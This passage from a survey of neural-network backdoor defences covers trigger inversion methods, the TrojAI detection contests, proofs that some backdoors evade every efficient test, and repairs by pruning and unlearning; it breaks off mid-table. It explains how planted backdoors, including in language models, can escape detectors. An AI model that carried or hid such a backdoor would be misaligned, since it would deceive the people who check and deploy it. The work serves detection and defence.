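BAN's developers ran this comparison and also wrote the improved version of BTI-DBF. Their figures are useful evidence about where the older methods fail, but weaker evidence that BAN would detect 97% of the backdoors in a collection assembled by someone else. TrojAI's contests were more independent, but the teams knew the kinds of trigger in advance, so the results do not measure how well a search works on unfamiliar kinds.

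### Starting from one picture

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) introduced SmoothInv, a method that recovers a trigger from a single clean image. It aimed to reduce the amount of clean data needed rather than to cover more kinds of trigger.

With only one picture, an ordinary search tends to find an adversarial example that fools the model on that picture alone. SmoothInv makes this harder by adding random noise to the picture 40 times and averaging the model's outputs. A delicate adversarial change usually stops working when noise covers it, while a backdoor trigger often survives. If G_t is the averaged probability of label t, the search is

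minimise over p: −ln G_t(x + p), with ‖p‖ ≤ ε

The change p can affect any pixel, and there is no mask. The size of p, ‖p‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Sun and Kolter fix a limit ε on this size in advance. The search can reach that limit for every label, so size no longer indicates which label has a backdoor.

The method replaces the size test with a test of transfer. After finding p on one picture, it adds p to other clean pictures and measures how often the model outputs t. In the study, p usually worked on the other pictures when t was the true target label, but rarely when t was a clean label. Because this test judges each label separately, it can work on a model with only two classes, unlike the anomaly index. One of the four models in the study had two classes.

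The table gives the average attack success rate of triggers recovered from ten different starting pictures, one at a time.

| Model and trigger | Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | Search without noise | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, polygon | 100% | 12% | 36% | 88% |
| Two ImageNet classes, square | 54% | 16% | 54% | 88% |
| ImageNet, nine pixels | 99% | 0% | 84% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, one pixel | 80% | 0% | 85% | 99.5% |

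These figures are somewhat favourable to SmoothInv, because Sun and Kolter assumed the target label was already known and reported the most successful trigger for each starting picture after trying two size limits and four noise levels. The transfer test picked out the right label in all four models, but they left detection on a larger collection, including clean models, to future work.

Such a test could give false alarms. A change of size 10, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, alters each value by about 7 on a scale of 0 to 255. That is within the limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set for their universal perturbations of clean networks. SmoothInv would not necessarily find such perturbations, which were computed from many pictures and not aimed at a chosen label, but changes of this size can transfer without a backdoor.

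SmoothInv works for patches, but Sun and Kolter report that it does not apply to warps or filters, probably because a limit on the total change to the pixels describes them poorly. Its advantage is that it needs very little data, although the defender still needs a few more clean pictures to test for transfer.

The next table summarises the methods. "Clean data" is the amount used for detection, or for recovering the trigger in the case of SmoothInv.

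| Method | What it searches | Clean data | Triggers covered | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAGLE | Weighted sums of nearby pixels, or a mask and pattern | About 100 pictures per model, plus captured triggered ones | Patches, blends, filters, warps, sample-specific | Needs examples of each kind of trigger |
| FeatureRE | Changes to the picture that fix a few features | 10 pictures per class | Patches, filters, warps, sample-specific | Missed all 20 models with source- and sample-specific triggers |
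| UNICORN | A mask and pattern in a learned description | 10 pictures per class | Patches, blends, filters, warps, colour rounding | Flagged a third of clean models; missed the same 20 |
| BTI-DBF | Features that the proper task does not need | A small clean set | Sample-specific, colour rounding; patches, blends and warps with the penalty | Original version missed most patches and warps, and all blends |
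| BAN | Changes to the weights, then features | 1% of the training set's size | Patches, blends, warps, sample-specific, colour rounding | Missed 10% to 15% of blends in two network designs |
| SmoothInv | Pixel changes that survive noise | One picture, plus others to test transfer | Patches only | Does not apply to warps or filters |

### A common region in feature space

FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN place few restrictions on how the trigger looks, but they all assume that it has a consistent effect inside the network. Part of this assumption is true of any backdoor with a single target label. In most image classifiers, the last layer gives each label j a score of w_j·a + b_j, where a is the list of features. The model outputs t when

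(w_t − w_j)·a + b_t − b_j > 0 for every other label j

Each of these conditions divides feature space along a flat boundary, so the features that lead to t form a single region with flat sides. The features of every successful triggered picture must lie in that region, whether the trigger is a patch, a warp or something different each time.

However, ordinary pictures of class t also end up there. To recognise a backdoor, the defender needs triggered pictures to share something that these ordinary pictures lack, such as fixed values for a few neurons, and the geometry does not guarantee that they will.

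Wang and colleagues argue that a successful attack will normally produce such a difference, because mixing the trigger's features with ordinary ones would lower either the network's clean accuracy or the attack's success rate. They tested this with models trained to make the two kinds of feature overlap. This training lowered FeatureRE's accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the models' clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.7%. A user with no better model for comparison might not notice the drop in clean accuracy.

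A mask over individual neurons may not separate backdoor features from ordinary ones, even when the features are separable. Suppose a backdoor raises the activations of two neurons together, while the ordinary task depends on the difference between them. The two signals point in different directions in feature space, but each neuron carries both, so no choice of neurons isolates the backdoor. *BAN* acknowledges that a fixed mask does not always separate ordinary from backdoor features, and leaves better methods to future work.

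## How far a clean result can be trusted

When a search finds no abnormally short path, either the model has no backdoor or the search missed one. To judge which is more likely, the defender needs to know how often the search misses backdoors that someone else has planted in test models. TrojAI is the broadest test of this kind. Its evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks involving images, text, computer security and reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error).

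### The TrojAI contests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the contests in rounds. In most rounds it published some of the models for teams to practise on and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without an internet connection. Nobody could examine a hidden model by hand or adjust a detector while it ran. NIST kept the holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

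The first round came with 1,000 practice models. NIST later provided far fewer, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model, because a defender in the field may have few similar models to learn from.

Each detector gave a probability p that the model had a backdoor. NIST at first scored them by cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.69. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 2.3, and one with 99.9% confidence scores 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors any better at telling models apart. NIST therefore switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. In the second round, one detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for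 guessing.

The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion, except those for language models. The three teams are named after Purdue University (where researchers developed K-Arm), the research institute SRI, and Indiana University. A range covers only the rounds for which the team has a score.

| Task | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, 2020–21 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.61–0.71 |
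| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Text, five rounds, 2021–22 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Finding objects in pictures, two rounds, 2022–23 | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds, 2023 | – | 1.00 | – |
| Cyber: Android apps, 2023 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Cyber: network traffic, 2024 | – | 0.71 | – |

These scores probably make trigger inversion look better than it is. Reese and colleagues write that it achieved acceptable results in "more than half of the TrojAI rounds", and their table covers 17 of about 26. The table leaves out several cyber rounds, including one on PDF files. The standard for "acceptable" also seems low, since the table includes the network traffic round, where the only score is 0.71.

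The perfect scores in reinforcement learning are weak evidence for the shortcut search. For those rounds, Reese and colleagues describe a method that measures how much each part of an agent's view affects its next move, and a second network learns to recognise the pattern typical of backdoored agents. They note that this method does not explicitly recover a trigger. In one example, an ordinary agent reacted against moving into lava and the backdoored agent did not.

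Trigger inversion is limited by the computation it requires and by its need for a trigger that is small and consistent in feature space. Reese and colleagues note that it can also work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target label, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary pattern.

### What a clean result means for one model

The AUC alone does not give the chance that a clean result is wrong. For a rough estimate, suppose that a detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.91, the defender can choose a threshold that catches 83% of the backdoored models and clears 83% of the clean ones. At that threshold, a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor by about five (0.83/0.17).

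In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, 17% of the models this detector cleared would still have one. If only 1% of models have backdoors, that figure falls to 0.2%, but about 95% of the models the detector flags are false alarms. The defender therefore needs some idea of how common backdoors are among the supplier's models, which can't be learned from contest scores.

The estimate also assumes that the model resembles those in the contest. NIST tested the image detectors from each of rounds two, three and four on models from the other two. SRI's fourth-round detectors did well on fourth-round models but poorly on earlier ones. Fourth-round detectors from a team that included Purdue also worked well on second-round models and reasonably well on third-round ones. NIST scored the detectors by cross-entropy, so some of the decline may come from badly calibrated probabilities rather than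 worse ranking.

The scores within a round seem trustworthy. The detectors NIST examined often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but they did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. This suggests the teams had probably not learned the test set by submitting repeatedly.

A separate analysis found that many detectors worked well across different network designs and datasets, but were much more sensitive to how long and how fast the model had trained, how accurate it was, and what the trigger was like. This is a problem for a defender, who can see the design of a downloaded model but may know little about its training and nothing about its trigger.

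The contest models also had reliable triggers, because NIST left out backdoored models whose triggers failed too often. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that usually fails. To test whether such backdoors are harder to detect, the evaluators ran every submitted detector on models that NIST had excluded from a 2023 question-answering round. The round had required a score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, and most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median AUC fell by less than 0.05, so the less reliable triggers did little to hide these backdoors. In a similar test on 12 language models, however, one of the four best detectors fell to roughly chance.

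### Why gradient descent can find a trigger

A backdoor usually tolerates some variation in its trigger. Reese and colleagues report that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs, so inputs close to the trigger also activate the backdoor, at least partly. The search depends on this tolerance because gradient descent starts from a change that looks nothing like the trigger and can improve it only if a slightly better change gives a slightly higher score for the target label.

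Suppose a trigger has 16 pixels, each black or white, which makes 65,536 possible patterns. If every correct pixel raises the score for the target label a little, the defender can start with any pattern, flip one pixel at a time, and keep each flip that raises the score. This takes 17 tests. If the score rose only for the exact pattern, the defender might have to test nearly all 65,536.

A trigger with little tolerance is therefore harder to recover, even if it works just as well for the attacker. Hwang and Seok (2026) also point out this difference in *What Response Marginals Miss*.

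### How much the backdoor changes the task

Reese and colleagues include an analysis in which the Indiana team argues that a backdoor is harder to detect the less it changes the model's task. The team treats the task with and without the attacker's backdoor as two probability distributions over inputs and their labels. It measures the change as the distance d between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of labelled inputs. This distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

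Four quantities control the distance:

- Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger works.
- κ (kappa) is how many times more common those inputs are, in ordinary data, than the same inputs with the trigger.
- β (beta) is how common triggered inputs are in the backdoored task, relative to how common their clean originals are in ordinary data.
- Δ (delta) is how much the labels and relative frequencies of triggered inputs differ between the two tasks, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap.

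If triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoored task as in ordinary data, which means that κβ ≥ 1, then

d ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B), where Z = 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β·Pr(B)

Z makes the probabilities in the backdoored task sum to one. In the team's theorem, d is below this limit by at most Pr(B)/κ, and the gap is smaller when Δ is high. If a trigger almost never occurs by chance, κ is very large, so d nearly equals the limit.

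Take a model with ten equally common classes, a trigger of this rare kind, and β = 0.1. If the trigger works on a single source class, Pr(B) is 0.1 and d is about 0.01. If it works on all nine non-target classes, Pr(B) is 0.9 and d is about 0.08, so by this measure the universal trigger changes the task about eight times as much. This is consistent with searches having difficulty finding source-specific triggers, although the formula does not describe any particular search.

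Real backdoors also respond to near-copies of the trigger. The Indiana team includes these near-copies in Pr(B), which makes it larger, so the tolerance that helps gradient descent also increases the distance between the tasks. As a side effect, the model may give wrong answers on some inputs without the trigger, which increases β.

Reducing the distance too far weakens the attack. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), which uses the same parameters, notes that a very small β makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn and eventually lowers the attack success rate.

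The defender cannot calculate d for a suspect model, because three of the four quantities depend on which inputs carry the trigger, and the fourth depends on where the trigger works. The distance also does not account for computing time. Two tasks can differ substantially and still be hard to tell apart if finding the difference takes too many steps.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

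In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can exploit this kind of difficulty. In their definition, a backdoor comes with a secret key, and anyone who holds it can change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

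A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester who can run the model but not look inside it cannot detect the backdoor. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even when the tester can also see the model's design and every weight.

Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who lacks the key can't use examples of triggered inputs to help make new ones.

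Black-box undetectability matters even to a defender who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which this backdoored model differs from the original, even if it can read the weights. Trigger inversion would therefore fail. The defender might still notice something odd in the network's structure, because the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from someone who examines the weights.

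The second theorem does prove this for one training method. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, then a backdoor exists that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and the training data. One small, fixed change activates the backdoor on every input, so the model has the kind of shortcut that Neural Cleanse was designed to find. But the method also depends on a search being able to find the shortcut, and that assumption fails here. An efficient search that found such changes in the backdoored models but not in clean ones would detect the backdoor, which is impossible if the lattice problems are hard.

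Goldwasser and colleagues call this second result a proof of concept. It covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, in which training adjusts only the output weights. Most networks in use have many layers, and gradient descent adjusts all of them. In 2022 it was an open question whether this backdoor could survive such training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger form of white-box undetectability and calls constructions that rely on obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable, "far from practical".

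Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, but they find that this also has limits. They prove that a malicious trainer can return a network that further gradient descent leaves unchanged. Another option is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This protects only against triggers that are small compared with the noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

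### Backdoors that enter only through labels

An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less control than a malicious trainer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that such an attacker cannot cryptographically protect the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Protection here would mean that the attacker can install the rule efficiently but no efficient defender can reconstruct it.

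The theorem requires that the rule influence training only through the labels of the training examples, and that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate. The defender has the weights, knows the training procedure, and has a sample of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers.

The proof treats the backdoored model as a test for triggers, since anyone can run it on an input and see whether the backdoor responds. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of the others, the test's overall error rate is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned, from labelled examples, the rule that separates triggered inputs from the rest. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and expect to learn the rule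 equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker could not have installed it through efficient training either.

A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept the rule secret. One rule depended on a single position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn by gradient descent, and both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. On three published text backdoors, the attacker's average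 accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

These results give little reassurance when a search finds nothing, because the defender then has no triggered examples to learn from. Kaneko states that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour.

One experiment began without labelled examples. It used PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method for text, to propose likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model to label them. The backdoor activated only when every string in a certain set appeared in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search an advantage by telling it which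 response the attacker had chosen.

### How many queries recovery takes

Hwang and Seok give the defender unlimited computing power and count how many times the defender has to query the model. They study functional recovery, which means finding any trigger whose attack success rate reaches a given threshold, whether or not it is the attacker's own. The defender knows the target label, a list of candidate triggers, and a list of H possible models, one of which is the suspect. Each query applies a candidate trigger to an input and returns only the predicted label.

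They construct two families of models that look the same by two natural measures. Every candidate has the same attack success rate on corresponding models in both families. If the suspect is equally likely to be any model in its family, each query also returns each label with the same probability. But for families of at least 12 models, the number of queries that guarantees recovery is

log₂(2H/3) in the first family, and H/3 − 1 in the second

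The difference comes from the labels the model returns when a candidate fails. With H = 48 possible models, the hardest part of the first family is a group of 32. Each well-chosen query halves this group, so five queries identify the model. In the second family, wrong labels are just as frequent, but in the worst case each query rules out only one of 16 models, so the defender needs 15 queries. With 786,432 possible models, the first family requires 19 queries and the second requires 262,143. If the defender learns only whether the model returned the target label, both families require H − 1 queries.

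Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers for both families with 12, 24 and 48 models. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the construction, so the exact query counts apply to these networks too. The difference in growth remains if the defender accepts any fixed chance of failure below 100%.

They give a simpler bound for a defender who tests candidates at random. If a share ρ of the candidates work, the chance of missing all of them in L independent tries is (1 − ρ)^L, assuming the defender can reliably tell whether each one works. In the 16-pixel example, if the backdoor accepts any pattern with at most three wrong pixels, about 1.1% of patterns work, and 300 random tries find one 96% of the time. If only the exact pattern works, 300 tries succeed 0.5% of the time. An unsuccessful random search is therefore good evidence against a backdoor that tolerates wrong pixels, but almost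 no evidence against one that requires the exact pattern.

The two families are artificial, and a real defender has no list of possible models. A defender who has the weights can also calculate gradients, which may provide much more information than a label. Still, the theorem shows that a trigger's success rate, even combined with how often each query returns each label, is not enough to determine how long a search must run before a clean result counts as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

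### Do the theorems conflict?

Kaneko's results are compatible with those of Goldwasser and colleagues because they cover different attackers. The undetectable backdoors require an attacker who controls the model or the randomness in training, and Kaneko's theorem excludes such attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable. Kaneko's theorem does not settle whether they are, because a defender may be able to reconstruct a rule from examples but have no efficient way to tell that the model has a backdoor.

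Hwang and Seok's query counts are consistent with Kaneko. They measure how many runs it takes to find a first working trigger, while Kaneko assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of triggers. A backdoor could be slow to find but easy to learn once the defender has examples.

Which result matters depends on who trained the model. In the case TrojAI focused on, an outside supplier controls the whole process, so Kaneko's theorem gives no protection. The theorem is more useful to a firm that trains its own model on internet data, where an attacker may have changed some labels but doesn't control the training. If that firm later catches an input that activates a backdoor, it can collect more such inputs and try to learn the rule behind them.

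## Removing the backdoor by pruning or unlearning

When the search finds an abnormally short path, the defender can use the recovered trigger to repair the model. They can either prune the neurons that respond to the trigger or retrain the model to ignore it, which is called unlearning. Wang and colleagues tried both methods on the six backdoored models in the Neural Cleanse study. They tested each repair with the attacker's original trigger, which a real defender would not have.

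### Pruning with the recovered trigger

The defender chooses one layer of the network, usually a late one, and then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on clean pictures, with and without the recovered trigger, and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Rank the neurons by how much the trigger raises their activation.
3. Set the output of the highest-ranked neuron to zero, then the next, and so on down the list.
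4. Stop when the recovered trigger no longer works.

Stopping early matters because most neurons also contribute to the model's normal task. In the traffic-sign model (GTSRB), switching off 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero but lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The stopping rule worked because the recovered trigger and the attacker's trigger lost their effect at about the same rate.

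The defender has to remove 30% of the neurons, even though the top 1% are enough to activate the backdoor on their own. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still carry the trigger's effect to the output after the top ones are gone.

How well pruning works depends heavily on the layer. In the YouTube Face model, pruning the second-to-last layer until attack success fell to 1.6% also cut clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. That layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought attack success below 1% in all four BadNets models, while accuracy dropped by less than 0.8 points and at most 8% of the neurons had to be switched off.

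Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, saw a similar difference in a small digit classifier, although they selected neurons differently. Removing two neurons from the last convolutional layer left an attack success rate of 0.43% and an accuracy of 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the next layer, which is fully connected, left an attack success rate of 4.42% and an accuracy of 92.48%.

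### When the two triggers use different neurons

Pruning failed on Trojan Square, one of the two face-recognition models altered by Trojan Attack. After Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. The two triggers have few top neurons in common in this model.

A small example shows how this defeats the stopping rule. Suppose a model outputs the target label whenever the activations of four neurons add up to more than 2. The activations are (0, 0, 0, 0) for clean pictures, (2, 1, 0, 0) for the recovered trigger, and (0, 1, 1, 1) for the attacker's trigger. Both triggers work because their activations add up to 3. Switching off the first neuron lowers the recovered trigger's total to 1, so the defender stops, but the attacker's trigger still works because its total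 remains 3.

The mismatch also weakened a filter that Wang and colleagues built to reject pictures containing the trigger. Such a filter could protect users while the defender repairs the model. It rejects any picture that strongly activates the recovered trigger's top neurons. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean pictures, it missed less than 1.7% of triggered pictures in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

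A defender can also search for the neurons directly, without using a pixel pattern to find them. FeatureRE returns a mask over the neurons that appear to carry the backdoor. It then repairs the model by reversing the sign of every activation under the mask and leaving the rest unchanged. If the trigger pushes one of these neurons to 5, the next layer receives −5, so a signal that used to raise the target label's score now lowers it.

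Using ten clean pictures per class, the repair cut the average attack success rate of warps, photo filters and sample-specific triggers from 96.8% to about 0.3%. No model lost more than 0.6 percentage points of clean accuracy. The repair can only be used if FeatureRE's search has found the backdoor.

### Unlearning with the recovered trigger

For unlearning, Wang and colleagues of Neural Cleanse took a random 10% of the original training data, free of triggers, and stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of it without changing any labels. They then trained the model on this set for one epoch, meaning a single pass through the data. For the traffic-sign model, that is about 3,500 pictures, some 700 of them with the trigger. (PubFig has so few training pictures that they used all of them.)

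They compared this with retraining on clean pictures alone. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of the attacker's trigger, followed by accuracy on clean pictures.

| Model | Before repair | Unlearning with the recovered trigger | Retraining on clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.90% / 98.54% | 0.57% / 97.69% | 93.37% / 97.38% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.40% / 96.51% | 0.14% / 92.91% | 95.69% / 92.02% |
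| YouTube Face | 97.20% / 97.50% | 6.70% / 97.90% | 95.10% / 97.80% |
| PubFig | 97.03% / 95.69% | 6.09% / 97.38% | 93.30% / 97.69% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% / 70.80% | 3.70% / 79.20% | 10.91% / 79.50% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% / 71.40% | 0.00% / 78.80% | 0.00% / 79.50% |

Retraining on clean data alone left attack success above 93% in the four BadNets models, so nearly all of the drop from unlearning came from the recovered trigger. That trigger was also a good substitute for the attacker's, which left attack success between 0% and 1.41% when used for unlearning.

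The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, in the traffic-sign model. Retraining on clean pictures alone lowered that model's accuracy even more, which suggests that the loss came from retraining on a small sample and not from the triggered pictures.

Unlearning succeeded on Trojan Square, where pruning had failed, but this doesn't show that the recovered trigger closely matched the original, because retraining on clean data alone had reduced attack success to 10.91%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Trojan Attack depends on a few finely adjusted neurons, which ordinary retraining easily disturbs, whereas BadNets spreads the backdoor through all the layers. Both Trojan Attack models also became more accurate, because the attack had damaged their ordinary performance and retraining restored it.

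Unlearning takes more computation than pruning, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes 10 to 100 times less than training a new model. It also requires some of the training data, which a defender who downloaded the model may not have. Wang and colleagues report that the amount of data made little difference, but a later test with very few pictures gave a much worse result.

### Several triggers for one label

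If an attacker has planted several triggers for the same target label, a single repair may leave some of them working, because the search returns only one trigger per label.

Wang and colleagues planted nine backdoors in a traffic-sign model, each triggered by a white square in a different place: one for each corner, each edge and the centre of the picture. Every square made the model give signs the same label more than 90% of the time. One round of search and unlearning found and removed only one of the triggers. After the third round, all nine had success rates below 5%. The same procedure reduced the success rate of every trigger to below 1% in the digit model, 5% in YouTube Face and 4% in PubFig.

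Three rounds were enough for nine triggers, so some rounds must have weakened several at once. This is plausible for squares of the same size and colour, since a network that learns to ignore one may partly ignore the others. Nine triggers with nothing in common could take more rounds, and each round requires a new search.

Unlearning can also help when there are too many target labels for the anomaly index to work. Wang and colleagues tested this on a traffic-sign model with a backdoor for each of its 43 labels. After they unlearned the recovered triggers for all the labels, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%. A defender who suspects a model but can't identify the target can therefore repair every label, provided the search still recovers effective triggers.

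### Fine-Pruning

Other repairs need no recovered trigger, which makes them useful when the search has failed. One of the earliest came a year before Neural Cleanse, from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*. (Two of them had worked on BadNets. This Liu is not the one behind ABS.)

Backdoor neurons are often dormant, or nearly inactive, on clean pictures. The defender therefore records each neuron's average activation on clean inputs and switches off the least active first. This usually removes neurons that have no effect, then the backdoor neurons, then the ones that the ordinary task needs. Without a trigger to test, the defender can't see when the backdoor stops working, so they keep pruning until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The defender then fine-tunes the model by briefly retraining it on clean data, starting from its current weights.

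Neither pruning nor fine-tuning is reliable alone. Pruning fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task. In a face-recognition model with such a backdoor, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data fails if the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs don't activate, because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on some training input.

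The table shows the attack success rate for both kinds of backdoor.

| Task | Backdoor neurons | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly dormant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared with the task | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Mostly dormant | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Shared with the task | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly dormant | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
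| Traffic signs | Shared with the task | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because that backdoor had no fixed target, so any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

Liu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose and may end at a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights first. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, but only because fine-tuning would then amount to training a new model from scratch.

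Later tests of Fine-Pruning gave very different results. On CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets patch, Wu and Wang found that it reduced attack success to 5.3%. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, found that attack success was still 96.7% after Fine-Pruning. The two studies used different networks and amounts of clean data, and both groups were comparing Fine-Pruning with a competing method of their own. A defender can't assume that Fine-Pruning will work on one network because it worked on another.

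### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang's method, ANP, finds backdoor neurons with the same kind of neuron noise that *BAN* later used for detection. The noise made the backdoored models they tested misclassify inputs, mostly as the target label, so the neurons most sensitive to the noise are good candidates for removal.

ANP gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and solves

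minimise over m: α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ and ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here L is the average loss on clean pictures, w and b are the weights and biases, and δ and ξ are the noise, with every value between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the masks high for neurons needed for the ordinary task. The second term lowers the masks for neurons that greatly increase the loss when disturbed. The parameter α balances the two terms.

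All masks start at 1. In each step, ANP chooses noise that increases the loss, then adjusts the masks to reduce the objective. After 2,000 steps, it switches off every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and restores the rest to full strength. It doesn't retrain any weights. The network in the main tests has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP needs very little data to set the masks.

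Using 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, Wu and Wang compared repair methods on six backdoors, including blends, stripes and sample-specific triggers. ANP reduced the average attack success rate from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning reduced the success rate only to 21.3% and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate reduced the success rate to 3.0% but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, probably because large updates overwrite useful features that 500 pictures can't restore.

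ANP's noise has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Against a blended trigger, ANP with ε = 0.1 left the attack success rate at 65.2% with one noise step and 0.9% with ten. With ε = 0.4, one step left it at 0.5%, but ten left it at 31.3% because strong noise makes too many ordinary neurons look suspicious. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 94.3% in all four cases, so a defender checking only clean accuracy would not notice the failures.

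Wu and Wang propose tuning the settings on a known backdoor. They found that an α chosen for BadNets also worked for the blend. The defender would first have to plant the known backdoor in a similar model. Different networks may also need different settings. Wu and Wang had to halve ε before the method worked on MobileNet-V2, a smaller network.

### Adversarial unlearning

Ordinary unlearning finds a trigger once and then trains the model to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues combine the two steps in a method called I-BAU, which looks for a new harmful change after each update to the model:

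minimise over θ: max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of average loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

The model f has weights θ, and y is the correct label of picture x. The change δ is the same for every picture, like a trigger, and C limits its size. The inner search looks for a change that makes the model give wrong labels, and any wrong label counts, so the defender doesn't have to guess a target label. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite the change.

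Simply alternating between these steps, with an existing method for finding universal perturbations, gave erratic results. One reason is that the inner search never quite reaches the worst change. I-BAU corrects for this by estimating how the worst change would move as the weights change:

gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)·∂H/∂δ

where H is the loss being optimised. A one-number example shows what the second term does. Let H = θδ − δ²/2. The worst change is δ = θ, which gives a loss of θ²/2, so at θ = 2 the true slope is 2. Suppose the search stops early, at δ = 1. The first term is then just δ, or 1, only half the true slope. The worst δ moves one-for-one with θ, so dδ/dθ is 1, and ∂H/∂δ is θ − δ, also 1. The second term therefore adds the missing 1. In a real network the correction is only approximate.

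The next table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 models that Zeng and colleagues repaired with 5,000 clean pictures. "Neural Cleanse" means a search followed by unlearning.

| Backdoor | No repair | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
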